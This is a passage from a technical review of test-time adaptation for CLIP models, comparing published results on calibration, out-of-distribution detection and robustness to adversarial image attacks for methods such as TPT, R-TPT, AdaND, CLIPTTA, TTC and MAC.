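There is little evidence on whether the repaired confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Liang and colleagues report Brier scores, which reflect both calibration and this separation. CoTS lowered TPT's average Brier score from 16.4% to 14.4%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 14.2%. Without EuroSAT, CoTS and zero-shot CLIP differ by only 0.05 points. CoTS therefore seems to make TPT's confidence about as informative as zero-shot CLIP's.

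The KL objective might separate right answers from wrong ones better. On DTD, its mean confidence was 73% on right answers and 36% on wrong ones, whereas TPT's mean confidence on wrong answers was 61%. Some overconfidence remains, because the KL objective's figures imply a mean confidence of about 53% at an accuracy of 47%. Choi and colleagues show this separation for only one dataset and don't give the corresponding figures for zero-shot CLIP. It would help the clinic that accepts every label above 90% to know how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one under zero-shot CLIP, CoTS and the KL objective, measured on the same images, but none of these papers reports this.

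## Whether adaptation weakens OOD detection

Inflated confidence lowers AUROC only when it changes the ranking of the images, which can happen even if adaptation treats every image the same way.

Suppose there are three candidate classes and adaptation doubles every logit. For each image, the table shows how far the top class's logit is above each of the other two before adaptation.

| Image | Leads | Confidence before | Confidence after |
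|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known, clear | 3 and 3 | 91% | 99.5% |
| Known, close between two classes | 0.5 and 5 | 62% | 73% |
| Unknown image A | 0.3 and 5 | 57% | 65% |
| Unknown image B | 1 and 1 | 58% | 79% |

If A is the only unknown image, both known images rank above it before and after the logits are doubled, so AUROC stays at 100%. If B is the only one, AUROC falls from 100% to 50%, because B overtakes the less certain known image. Doubling the logits squares the odds between any two classes. B's two less likely classes started at 21% each and lose most of that, whereas the less certain known image still has one strong alternative class. With only two candidate classes, the ranking couldn't change, because confidence would depend only on the gap between the two logits.

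Real methods also sharpen some images more than others, so only a measurement can show what happens to the ranking.

### Results for episodic methods

Sheng and colleagues measured AUROC on the ten fine-grained datasets with the ResNet-50, treating half of each dataset's classes as unknown. The accuracies below come from the same test and cover only the known classes. The ECE figures come from the calibration test, which used the full class lists.

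| Method | AUROC | Change in AUROC | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.20% | – | 61.42% | 5.70% |
| C-TPT | 65.57% | −0.63 | 62.56% | 6.61% |
| TPS | 65.10% | −1.10 | 61.45% | 21.16% |
| TPT | 64.60% | −1.61 | 61.80% | 11.30% |
| ZERO | 63.62% | −2.59 | 59.96% | not measured |
| R-TPT | 63.60% | −2.61 | 60.58% | 11.32% |
| MTA | 63.54% | −2.66 | 61.56% | 12.20% |
| RLCF | 62.08% | −4.12 | 61.05% | 20.26% |

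All seven methods lowered the average AUROC. TPT's drop was small but occurred on all ten datasets. AUROC rose in only seven of the 70 method-dataset pairs. C-TPT improved it on Caltech101 (from 87.2% to 88.3%) and EuroSAT (from 56.8% to 59.2%), TPS on Pets, RLCF on EuroSAT and Aircraft, and ZERO on Cars and Aircraft. The two gains on Aircraft mean little because zero-shot CLIP's AUROC there is far below chance.

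The losses are also small compared with CLIP's errors before adaptation. With an AUROC of 66.2%, CLIP already misranks about one pair in three, and TPT misranks fewer than two more in every hundred. Neither model's confidence is much help in detecting an unlisted flower species.

In the table, C-TPT has both the highest accuracy and the smallest loss of AUROC, while ZERO, R-TPT and RLCF are worse than zero-shot CLIP on both, so the methods don't appear to trade OOD detection for accuracy. The lower accuracy of those three methods comes entirely from EuroSAT, where only five candidate classes remain. Without EuroSAT, all seven methods gain 0.1 to 1.2 points of accuracy.

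These results support only the claim that episodic methods designed for accuracy usually make it slightly harder for CLIP with a ResNet-50 to detect closely related unknown classes. The test used one encoder, one split of each dataset into known and unknown classes, and confidence as the only detection score.

### AUROC and calibration do not fall together

TPS has the highest ECE of the episodic methods but the second-smallest loss of AUROC. RLCF is about as badly calibrated but loses nearly four times as much AUROC. TPS presumably raises confidence on known and unknown images by similar amounts, although nobody has compared the two increases directly. Across the six methods with both measurements, the correlation between ECE added and AUROC lost is 0.42, but it rises to 0.94 when TPS is excluded.

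Comparing one method across datasets also shows that overconfidence, as measured by ECE, is a poor guide to how much OOD detection a method has lost. TPT improved calibration on Caltech101, Pets and Cars, but its AUROC fell by 2.1, 3.0 and 1.5 points on those datasets. On DTD, its ECE rose by 16 points but its AUROC fell by only 1.0 point.

C-TPT appears to be the only calibration repair tested on unknown classes. On average, it avoids 84% of the calibration error that TPT adds and about 60% of the AUROC loss. However, on Pets and DTD, C-TPT is better calibrated than TPT but has a lower AUROC. C-TPT also changes how TPT tunes the prompt, so its higher average AUROC may come from different class vectors rather than better calibration.

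The later repairs don't settle whether adaptation weakens OOD detection. Choi and colleagues didn't test their objective on unknown classes, and the "out-of-distribution evaluation" in *D-TPT* uses only the ImageNet variants.

Liang and colleagues' confidence replacement combines TPT's answers with zero-shot CLIP's confidence, so its AUROC must equal zero-shot CLIP's, which is 66.20% in this test. The method needs one zero-shot prediction for the original image, a small addition to the 64 views that TPT already processes. A developer can therefore keep TPT's accuracy without weakening OOD detection relative to zero-shot CLIP. CoTS doesn't guarantee this, because it chooses a different temperature for each image and can change how images rank by confidence.

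### Separating the detector from the classifier

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, also separate the two tasks, but they freeze the classifier and adapt a detector. By "noisy" they mean a stream that contains images of unknown classes, not images with noisy pixels.

The first experiment tested how unknown images affect existing methods, using the ViT-B/16 model. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) served as known, and four other datasets supplied the unknown images. An adaptive cut-off on confidence determined which images to reject. Zero-shot CLIP rejected 91.1% of the unknown images on average. TPT rejected 91.5% when it adapted only to images of known classes, which requires the true labels, but only 79.4% when it adapted to every image. TPT resets after every image, so the drop probably occurred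 because adapting to an unknown image made the model more confident about that same image.

A simple remedy is to adapt only to images that pass the confidence cut-off. With this filter, TPT again rejected 91.5% of unknown images. On ImageNet, it rejected slightly more unknown images than zero-shot CLIP (84.5% compared with 82.4%) but classified fewer known images correctly. Cao and colleagues count a wrongly rejected known image as an error, so a stricter cut-off could produce this pattern without any change in AUROC.

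Filtering worked much less well for Tent, an older method that minimises entropy by adjusting normalisation layers and keeps its changes for later images. When the unknown images were street-view house numbers, the share rejected fell from 98.4% to 52.9%. A few unknown images passed the filter early on, and Cao and colleagues found that such images often produced gradients about ten times as large as those from known images. Each update made the model more confident on later unknown images, so more of them passed the filter.

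Their own method, AdaND, never updates CLIP. It trains a single linear layer to label image vectors as known or unknown:

1. Zero-shot CLIP labels each test image by comparing its confidence with the adaptive cut-off, which splits recent scores into two groups with as little variation within each as possible.
2. The linear layer learns from these labels, in batches of 128 images.
3. After the first ten updates, the layer takes over from CLIP in deciding which images to reject. CLIP still classifies the rest.
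4. After every eight test images, the system adds an artificial image made of Gaussian noise, so that the stream always contains something to reject.

The last step matters because the cut-off is set to separate two groups even when there is only one. On an ImageNet stream without unknown images, the detector rejected so many known images that accuracy was only 37.5%. Adding the noise images raised accuracy to 64.0%.

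With ImageNet as the known set, AdaND raised zero-shot CLIP's average AUROC from 90.8% to 95.6% over four sets of unknown images: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Texture. The false-positive rate (FPR95), which is the share of unknown images accepted when the cut-off accepts 95% of known ones, fell from 42.7% to 16.0%. AdaND took 0.127 seconds per image, compared with 0.113 for CLIP and 0.322 for TPT.

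A detector trained on CLIP's decisions can outperform CLIP, possibly because its linear layer uses the whole image vector, whereas confidence reflects only how the candidate classes compare. In each run, all the unknown images come from one dataset, so they have a lot in common. The layer can learn from the images CLIP rejects and then recognise similar ones that CLIP would have accepted. If this is the reason, AdaND should help less when known and unknown images come from the same dataset.

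### Losses for streams with unknown classes

AdaND leaves CLIP's classifications as they were, so it can't show whether adaptation can improve accuracy and OOD detection together. Lafon and colleagues tried to do both with CLIPTTA, which adjusts the normalisation layers of the image encoder, with ten gradient steps per batch. It first predicts a class for each image in a batch and treats that class's description as the image's caption. With $v_i$ for an image vector and $\hat t_j$ for the vector of the caption predicted for image $j$, the probability that image $i$ matches caption $j$ is

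$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,\hat t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i,\hat t_l)/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

The sum runs over the $N$ captions in the batch, so a class predicted for 20 images counts 20 times. For two classes $a$ and $b$, with probabilities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and with $N_a$ and $N_b$ images predicted as each, the gradient that they derive simplifies to

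$$\nabla_{v_i}\mathcal L = q_aq_b\log\frac{q_a}{q_b}\cdot\frac{N_aN_b}{(N_aq_a+N_bq_b)^2}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

up to a constant for the temperature. If the two classes are equally common in the batch, the fraction equals 1 and the step is the same as for ordinary entropy. If 127 of 128 predictions are $a$, an image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets a step only 1/46 as large.

With two classes, the step always favours the class with the higher probability, as entropy minimisation does. With more classes, it can change which class is predicted, and so can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose an image has class probabilities of 45%, 44% and 11%, and the batch contains 10, 60 and 58 predictions of those classes. A step of size 1 raises the first class's logit by 0.03 and the second's by 0.17, so the prediction changes to the second class. The step favours the second class over the first because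 it is predicted more often in the batch, whether or not it is the correct class for this image.

The full method also includes a term that keeps predictions spread over the classes and a memory of confident images. None of this is designed to identify unknown classes. For that, Lafon and colleagues add a second loss, outlier contrastive exposure (OCE). With $s_i$ for the confidence in image $i$ and $\alpha$ for a learned threshold, each image gets a weight $w_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(s_i-\alpha)$, and the loss is

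$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{OCE}}=-\left(\frac{\sum_i w_is_i}{\sum_i w_i}-\frac{\sum_i(1-w_i)s_i}{\sum_i(1-w_i)}\right)^2$$

The first fraction is an average confidence weighted towards images that look known, and the second is weighted towards images that look unknown. Lowering the loss widens the gap between the two averages, which directly changes the scores whose ranking AUROC measures.

The next table shows their results with the ViT-B/16, using ImageNet as the known set and Places as the unknown one.

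| Method | Treatment of suspected unknown images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | no adaptation | 90.1% | 43.8% |
| Tent | lowers entropy on all images | 49.9% | 89.4% |
| TDA | no special treatment | 82.1% | 59.8% |
| ETA | skips high-entropy images | 89.6% | 46.1% |
| CLIPTTA | no special treatment | 93.5% | 25.7% |
| UniEnt | raises their entropy | 95.4% | 17.1% |
| CLIPTTA with OCE | lowers their confidence | 97.7% | 9.7% |

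CLIPTTA with OCE also classified known images slightly more accurately than zero-shot CLIP, so higher accuracy doesn't have to weaken OOD detection. Even without OCE, CLIPTTA raised AUROC by 3.4 points. Lafon and colleagues say this is because the contrastive loss is less sensitive to unknown images, but they reported only accuracy when they tested the components separately.

These figures only partly support the claim that minimizing entropy weakens OOD detection. Tent's AUROC fell to the level of guessing, but ETA's hardly changed, and UniEnt did better than CLIPTTA without OCE. UniEnt lowers entropy on images that look known and raises it on the others, so its success suggests that the problem is lowering entropy on every image. TDA dropped eight points even though it has no entropy loss. Its cache may store unknown images under known classes, which would raise the scores of similar images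 later.

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, apply UniEnt's principle to ordinary image classifiers and don't test CLIP. They point out that corruption such as blur can make a classifier uncertain about images from known classes while it is confident about some from unknown classes, so a single score can sort images into the wrong group. Their method combines a score for similarity to the known classes with one for uncertainty. It beat the strongest alternatives on a joint measure of classification and rejection, by 2.1 points on corrupted CIFAR images and 1.3 on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet.

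Lafon and colleagues' results on corrupted images show how much this sorting matters. With both ImageNet and Places corrupted, zero-shot CLIP's AUROC was 68.6%. UniEnt lowered AUROC to 44.8%, probably because it made the model more confident on many unknown images and less confident on known ones. CLIPTTA with OCE raised AUROC to 89.0% and cut FPR95 from zero-shot CLIP's 89.2% to 43.2%.

A trade-off does appear when OCE gets too much weight. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 on uncorrupted images increased AUROC from 93.5% to 97.7% and left accuracy at 67.6%. At a weight of 100, AUROC reached 99.2%, but accuracy dropped to 56.6%. This is the reverse of the pattern that Sheng and colleagues describe.

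Every batch in these tests held 128 known and 128 unknown images. This mix favours the OCE loss, which needs two groups to separate. In a stream without unknown images, OCE would presumably lower the confidence of difficult known ones, and CLIPTTA has no equivalent of AdaND's artificial noise images.

### Using names for unknown classes

Other methods give CLIP extra class names. NegLabel, which involves no adaptation, searches a large vocabulary for words far in meaning from the candidate classes and adds them to the softmax. It treats an image as more likely to be unknown when more of the probability goes to these "negative labels". *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDE, which adapts the list to the stream of test images. DDE stores images that look clearly known or clearly unknown, then keeps the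 500 negative labels that match the unknown images much better than the known ones. It also models how the image vectors of each known class are distributed, which improves classification. Neither part requires gradient steps.

Their averages for ImageNet, over the same four sets of unknown images as in the AdaND tests, are:

| Method | What adapts | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 90.77% | 42.74% |
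| NegLabel | nothing | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| AdaND | linear detector | 95.58% | 16.00% |
| DDE | negative labels and class distributions | 97.89% | 9.80% |

The extra words alone therefore provide nearly half of DDE's gain in AUROC over zero-shot CLIP. In a test with SUN as the unknown set, adapting the list of negative labels raised the share of unknown images rejected from 84.0% to 96.0%, while modelling the known classes raised it only to 88.9%. Zhu and colleagues also found that using 1,000 labels instead of 500 lowered the harmonic mean of known-class accuracy and the rejection rate from 78.0% to 71.3%.

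The choice of unknown images can matter as much as the method. In the same paper, DMN rejected more iNaturalist images than zero-shot CLIP did (98.7% against 86.5%) but far fewer Texture images (46.3% against 78.5%). The AUROC gains of AdaND, CLIPTTA and DDE all come from tests whose known and unknown images belong to different datasets. A negative label such as a plant name can help reject an iNaturalist photograph when the known classes are ImageNet's, but it is less clear which word would help reject one airliner variant when the known classes include several others.

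## Whether adaptation makes CLIP easier or harder to attack

Zero-shot CLIP has almost no robustness to attack, so adaptation can hardly reduce it. When Sheng and colleagues attacked the ViT-B/16 in their benchmark, its accuracy was 0.00% on ImageNet and on eight fine-grained datasets, and 0.16% on Caltech101. These tests therefore mainly show whether adaptation adds robustness. Weaker attacks, and versions of CLIP trained to resist attack, are better for testing whether adaptation can reduce it.

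### Accuracy under transferred attacks

The table gives averages for the ViT-B/16 on nine of the ten fine-grained datasets, with the attacks computed on unadapted CLIP.

| Method | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Attacked ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.1% | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| C-TPT | 68.6% | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| TPS | 69.1% | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| TPT | 69.4% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| RLCF | 69.1% | 0.06% | 0.0% |
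| TTL | 68.3% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| MTA | 69.3% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| R-TPT | 68.3% | 39.6% | 38.6% |
| ZERO | 68.3% | 39.6% | 38.9% |

The averages leave out Aircraft because the benchmark's column for it probably holds accuracies on unattacked images. The benchmark lists 18.1% for zero-shot CLIP and 19.5% for R-TPT, but a later paper, *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026), measured 0.0% and 11.7% on Aircraft images attacked with the same radius and number of steps.

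On these nine datasets, every method is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ordinary images and at least as accurate on attacked ones. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that improving accuracy reduces robustness.

The three methods that reach 26% or more all combine several views of the image. This works better than changing only the text side of CLIP, as TPT, C-TPT and TPS do, because random distortions partly break up the attacker's pattern. Those three methods then classify a lightly altered copy of the attacked image, whose image vector is still too far from where it should be for a small adjustment to the class vectors to correct the error. Accuracy under attack also varies widely by dataset. R-TPT gets 76% of attacked Caltech101 images right, but only 28% on Cars and 5% on EuroSAT.

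Under weaker attacks, zero-shot CLIP keeps some of its accuracy, and TPT does not appear to reduce it. In the R-TPT paper, Sheng and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 with a radius of 1/255. Zero-shot CLIP classified 2.6% of Caltech101 images correctly, and TPT classified 7.0% correctly. Across three other attack algorithms on DTD, zero-shot CLIP averaged 7.8% and TPT averaged 22.6%. These comparisons are biased towards TPT because the attacks were optimised against the prompt that TPT then changed.

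### R-TPT and the entropy of the average

R-TPT starts from the fact that TPT's loss is the sum of the views' mean entropy and their disagreement with the average:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} H(p^b) \;+\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^b\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)$$

On an ordinary image, the confident views mostly agree, so the disagreement term is small. CLIP usually makes a very confident wrong prediction on an attacked image, so TPT is likely to keep that image along with the altered copies. The disagreement term then pulls the predictions for the copies towards an average that the attacked image has distorted.

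Suppose a model gives an attacked photograph of a cat a probability of 98% for "fox" and 2% for "cat", but gives each of two altered copies 70% for "cat" and 30% for "fox". The average prediction is 53% "fox". Its entropy is 0.69, of which 0.44 is the mean entropy of the views and 0.25 is disagreement between them. TPT's loss pushes all three predictions towards "fox", because that class leads in the average. A loss containing only the mean entropy pushes each view towards its own leading class. Each copy's push towards "cat" is then more than twice as strong as the attacked photograph's push towards "fox". (For two classes, the push is $p_1p_2\log(p_1/p_2)$, which is small when one class already has nearly all the probability.) Because all the views share the prompt, the net effect favours "cat".

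R-TPT therefore drops the disagreement term and takes one step to reduce the mean entropy. It then averages the predictions of all the views, weighting each view by its mean cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours. The attacked original gets almost no weight as a result.

Sheng and colleagues ran an ablation to measure how much each part contributes. The results are averages over ImageNet and its four variants with the ResNet-50, so the problem with Aircraft does not affect them.

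| Version | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| Prompt tuning only | 47.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain average of views | 42.7% | 29.5% |
| Weighted average of views | 44.8% | 33.4% |
| Plain average with tuning | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Weighted average with tuning (R-TPT) | 47.1% | 35.4% |

Plain averaging accounts for 29 of the 35 points that R-TPT gains on attacked images. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 points, but tuning more than makes up for that drop. The ablation doesn't compare R-TPT's loss with TPT's under the same averaging, so it doesn't show how much robustness comes from dropping the disagreement term.

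ZERO's results suggest that tuning isn't essential for robustness, since ZERO matches R-TPT on attacked images in the benchmark without any training. It takes a vote among confident views of the image. The attacked original is probably one of these views, but it contributes only one of about six votes. ZERO is also faster, taking 384 seconds per 1,000 ImageNet images compared with 598 for R-TPT.

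### Counterattacks on the image

The test-time counterattack (TTC) of Xing and colleagues changes the pixels instead of the prompt. It uses the "false stability" of attacked images to decide when to act:

1. TTC adds random noise to the image and measures how far the image vector moves, relative to its length.
2. If the vector moves by at least 20%, TTC treats the image as normal and classifies the noisy copy.
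3. Otherwise, it adjusts the pixels over a few gradient steps to push the vector as far as possible from where it started.
4. It combines the adjustments, giving later steps more weight, and classifies the result.

The procedure needs no label, and its objective does not steer it towards the right class. In experiments, however, moving away from the attacked position often restores the right answer.

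Across sixteen datasets, TTC raised robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% at an attack radius of 1/255, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. For a radius of 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps instead of two. Robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 56.0%.

These averages understate how much accuracy TTC usually loses on ordinary images because they include EuroSAT, where accuracy rises by 10.7 points with TTC and by exactly as much with random noise alone. Without EuroSAT, the average losses are 2.6 points in the first setting and 6.6 in the second. Accuracy falls most on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and 34.0% with five. A deployer who doesn't know how strong an attack will be has to choose the number of steps in advance, and choosing too many lowers accuracy for ordinary users.

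One of the sixteen datasets also makes the robustness results look better than they are. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, zero-shot CLIP is 52% accurate without any attack, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. TTC raises accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 52.9%, which is still close to chance.

Xing and colleagues also tried averaging nine flipped and cropped copies of each image. This reached 33.3% accuracy against the weaker attack, achieving most of TTC's gain with no average loss on ordinary images. It reached only 7.8% against the stronger attack, and its results varied much more from run to run.

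*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* introduces a multi-view version called MAC. It makes one altered copy of the image and runs a counterattack on both the original and the copy. To decide how much of each counterattack to apply, MAC rotates or shifts the view slightly, sometimes also adding blur, noise or a change of colour, and measures how far the image vector moves. It treats a large movement as a sign of attack, which is the opposite of TTC's rule. The two rules are compatible because Xing and colleagues found that attacked images resist only small amounts of noise and are unusually sensitive to larger amounts.

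MAC's weighting works almost like an on-off switch, although it is described as soft. With the published settings, the counterattack has 12% of its full strength at a movement of 0.68 and 88% at a movement of 0.72.

On ten fine-grained datasets with the ViT-B/32 and an attack radius of 4/255, MAC reached a robust accuracy of 45.2%, compared with 37.5% for R-TPT and 6.8% for TTC. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 58.7%, almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's 58.9%. MAC took 0.14 seconds per image in batches, while R-TPT, which handles images one at a time, took 6.7 seconds. TTC's low result is partly due to the settings. The attacker took 100 steps, ten times as many as in the original TTC experiments. TTC also appears to have run with two counterattack steps rather than the five meant for strong attacks, based on its 51.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

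### Choosing which views to trust

Two other methods from 2026 keep R-TPT's general scheme but try to judge the views better. Kim and Um, who also developed MAC, wanted to use fewer views. On Caltech101 with the ResNet-50, cutting R-TPT's altered copies of each image from 63 to 15 lowered its robust accuracy from 79.8% to 69.3%, since each bad view then has more influence.

SS-TPT gives each view two scores. The first is high if the prediction hardly changes after a further mild alteration, and the second is high if the view's image vector lies close to those of the other views. SS-TPT then rescales and combines the scores, giving the best view up to 55 times the weight of the worst. Original images that have been attacked score close to zero.

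SS-TPT also puts a disagreement term back into the loss. The term pulls each view towards a weighted average of the *other* views, so a view that scores badly has little influence on the target. Adding it to the full method raised robust accuracy from 45.5% to 46.8% on ten datasets with the ResNet-50, and ordinary accuracy from 54.2% to 55.1%. The gains are small, but they suggest that agreement between views is harmful only when the attacked image helps to set the target. Kim and Um also tried using the most confident view as the target, but this was the worst of the six choices they compared on Caltech101, because attacked views are often very confident.

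Random distortions can also destroy the small details that separate one dog breed from another. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) addresses this weakness with a method called A-TPT, which is unrelated to the A-TPT that spreads the class vectors. Their method estimates which parts of the image the encoder relies on, distorts those parts lightly and the rest heavily, and tunes the prompt on the resulting views. The final average gives more weight to views whose attention forms smooth regions than to views whose attention is scattered.

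The next table compares the test-time defences. The rows use different encoders, datasets and attacks, so it is best to compare each defence with R-TPT in the same row.

| Method | Encoder and datasets | Ordinary, zero-shot | Ordinary, with defence | Attacked, with defence | Attacked, R-TPT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TTC, radius 1/255 | ViT-B/32, sixteen | 61.5% | 59.8% | 39.2% | not tested |
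| TTC, radius 4/255 | ViT-B/32, sixteen | 61.5% | 56.0% | 20.6% | not tested |
| MAC, radius 4/255 | ViT-B/32, ten | 58.9% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 37.5% |
| SS-TPT, radius 4/255 | ViT-B/16, ten | 63.7% | 62.6% | 41.1% | 39.1% |
| Attention-guided, radius 4/255 | ViT-B/16, eight | 61.4% | 63.0% | 45.7% | 39.9% |

SS-TPT's lead over R-TPT is larger with the ResNet-50, where SS-TPT reached 46.8% and R-TPT reached 40.4%. Both methods used 15 altered copies in these tests. SS-TPT took about 0.74 seconds per image on Caltech101, less than half as long as R-TPT with 63 copies.

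The attention-guided method is the only one in the table that improves on zero-shot CLIP for both ordinary and attacked images. Its largest gain over R-TPT is on Pets, from 60.2% to 70.5%, which fits the idea that preserving fine detail helps. Reducing the number of views from 64 to 16 cut its time per image on Pets from 2.7 seconds to 0.53 seconds and lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

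Some of the other comparisons by Hai and colleagues are less reliable. On ImageNet and its variants with the ResNet-50 encoder, they report a robust accuracy of 35.8% for their method and 35.4% for R-TPT. The R-TPT figures are identical to the published ones, which come from a seven-step attack, but Hai and colleagues describe a one-step attack for this encoder. If the attacks differed, the 0.4-point difference doesn't show which method is more robust. Their comparison under three other attacks is labelled ViT-B/32, but it repeats R-TPT results that Sheng and colleagues obtained with another encoder.

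### Attackers who account for the defence

Nearly all the accuracies so far come from attacks optimised against plain CLIP, ignoring the defence. Changing the prompt does little to stop such attacks. Sheng and colleagues built attacks on DTD with six prompt templates, and zero-shot CLIP remained vulnerable to all of them. Processing the image helps much more, but testing how much of that protection is real requires attacks that take the processing into account.

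Xing and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is older than CLIP. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that "obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security", meaning that a defence can seem stronger than it is when it hides the gradient an attacker needs. The warning applies directly to the adaptation methods that block gradients, which the benchmark tested only with transferred attacks.

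An attacker can weaken these defences without knowing which one is in use. In the tests of MAC, one attack randomly altered the image while searching for an adversarial pattern, so that the pattern would carry over better to other systems. This removed around half of what the methods had gained under the standard attack. Average robust accuracy fell from 37.5% to 20.8% for R-TPT, from 25.8% to 14.5% for MTA and from 45.2% to 21.3% for MAC.

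Attacks computed through the whole defence are a stricter test. The table lists the results for the two defences whose developers ran such attacks.

| Defence | Encoder and datasets | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack that includes it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MAC | ViT-B/32, ten datasets | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| SS-TPT | ResNet-50, Caltech101 | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| SS-TPT | ResNet-50, DTD | 34.6% | 22.1% |

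MAC lost three fifths of its robust accuracy when an attacker optimised images against it. On the same images, TTC scored only 2.4%, while MTA scored 29.8% and R-TPT 36.2%, both far above MAC. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* presents MAC's result as evidence of resilience because TTC scored lower. None of these comparisons with MAC is fair, because the attack wasn't optimised against the other methods.

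SS-TPT lost less, but the attack on it was weaker, with a radius of 1/255 and seven steps. Seven steps may be too few to find a pattern that works against a defence with random components, so a stronger search could lower the figures further. R-TPT scored 27.1% on DTD under the standard attack but 18.9% under the one designed for SS-TPT. The two defences are similar, so an attack designed for R-TPT might also do more damage than the standard one.

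Neither of these evaluations includes attacks designed for R-TPT, MTA or ZERO, so the 26.7% and 39.6% in the benchmark remain upper limits. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include TTC's counterattack in the search, but don't report how well the attack works.

Combining views still helps against someone who downloads CLIP and runs a standard attack, which will fail on many images that would have fooled the undefended model. A deployer can't count on the same protection against someone who has guessed that the system alters its inputs.

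### CLIP models trained to resist attack

TeCoA is a CLIP model whose image encoder was fine-tuned on attacked images. This training makes it more robust but much less accurate on ordinary images. With the ResNet-50, its accuracy averages 36.2% across the ten fine-grained datasets, compared with 55.8% for plain CLIP.

Unlike plain CLIP, TeCoA has robustness that adaptation could erode. Kim and Um adapted a TeCoA model with the ViT-B/32 encoder and attacked it with a radius of 4/255:

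| Method | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---:|---:|
| TeCoA without adaptation | 32.3% | 11.6% |
| TPT | 31.3% | 14.3% |
| Plain average of views | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| R-TPT | 27.9% | 17.5% |
| SS-TPT | 28.1% | 18.1% |

All four methods raised accuracy on attacked images and lowered it on ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect under the trade-off view. Even TPT, which does not combine views in its final prediction, gained 2.7 points on attacked images. Again, these attacks didn't account for the adaptation.

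Sheng and colleagues also found losses on ordinary images when they adapted the ResNet-50 version of TeCoA in their benchmark. C-TPT raised accuracy by 0.3 points, but the other five episodic methods they tested lowered it, from 0.3 points for TPT to 2.2 for R-TPT. They left out RLCF because it gets its rewards from an ordinary CLIP model. Nearly all of the loss for TPT and TPS comes from EuroSAT. But ZERO and R-TPT also lose 1.4 and 2.0 points on the other nine datasets, so relying heavily on distorted views seems to work badly with this model.

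Counterattacks also gain little on TeCoA. TTC raised its robust accuracy from 26.5% to 29.1% at a radius of 1/255 and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.4 points. On FARE, a model trained against attacks without using labels, TTC raised robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%. Xing and colleagues explain that a counterattack depends on the image vector responding to small changes in the pixels, and that training against attacks weakens this response less in FARE than in TeCoA.

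Comparisons between trained and test-time defences need care, because the attack may not have targeted the trained model. On eight datasets with the ResNet-50, Kim and Um report a robust accuracy of 37.0% for TeCoA and 45.8% for SS-TPT. But the attack lowered TeCoA's accuracy by only 0.1 points, from 37.1% on ordinary images, probably because the attack images were optimised against plain CLIP. When Xing and colleagues attacked TeCoA's own weights at the same radius, though on other datasets, its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 26.5%.

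A fairer comparison uses the strongest available attack on each method. On the ten datasets with the ViT-B/32, MAC was 17.5% accurate when the attacker accounted for MAC's adaptation, and TeCoA was 11.6% accurate when the attacker used TeCoA's own weights. If the radius was 4/255 in both cases, MAC did better on attacked images and far better on ordinary ones (58.7% versus 32.3%). But TeCoA's figure is probably closer to its true robustness, because a fixed model has no random steps or hidden gradients to hinder the attacker.

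Online methods improve TeCoA's accuracy on ordinary images much more than episodic methods do. ECALP raised it by 5.0 points and TDA by 3.7, although DPE lowered it from 36.2% to 18.2%. The benchmark gives robust accuracy only for episodic methods, so it doesn't show whether a memory of earlier images helps online methods classify attacked images.

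## What happens when the test stream contains unknown, attacked or unevenly distributed images

An online method can misclassify an ordinary image because of an earlier image. Episodic methods can't fail this way because they reset after each image. The harm a bad image does to later predictions depends on what the method stores and when it replaces the stored data.

### How TDA's caches can mislead it

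TDA's design is still in use. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026), for example, keeps its rules for filling the caches and changes only the encoder that measures similarity. According to *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, the positive cache works as follows:

1. Unadapted CLIP classifies the new image, and TDA treats the predicted class as the image's label.
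2. If the cache holds fewer than three images with that label, TDA stores the new one, however uncertain the prediction is.
3. If all three slots are full, TDA finds the stored image with the highest entropy and replaces it if the new image has a lower entropy.
4. To classify an image, TDA raises the score of each class according to how closely the image resembles those stored under that class.

With $z_c$ for CLIP's logit, $v$ for the vector of the new image and $v_i$ for the vectors stored under class $c$, the new score is

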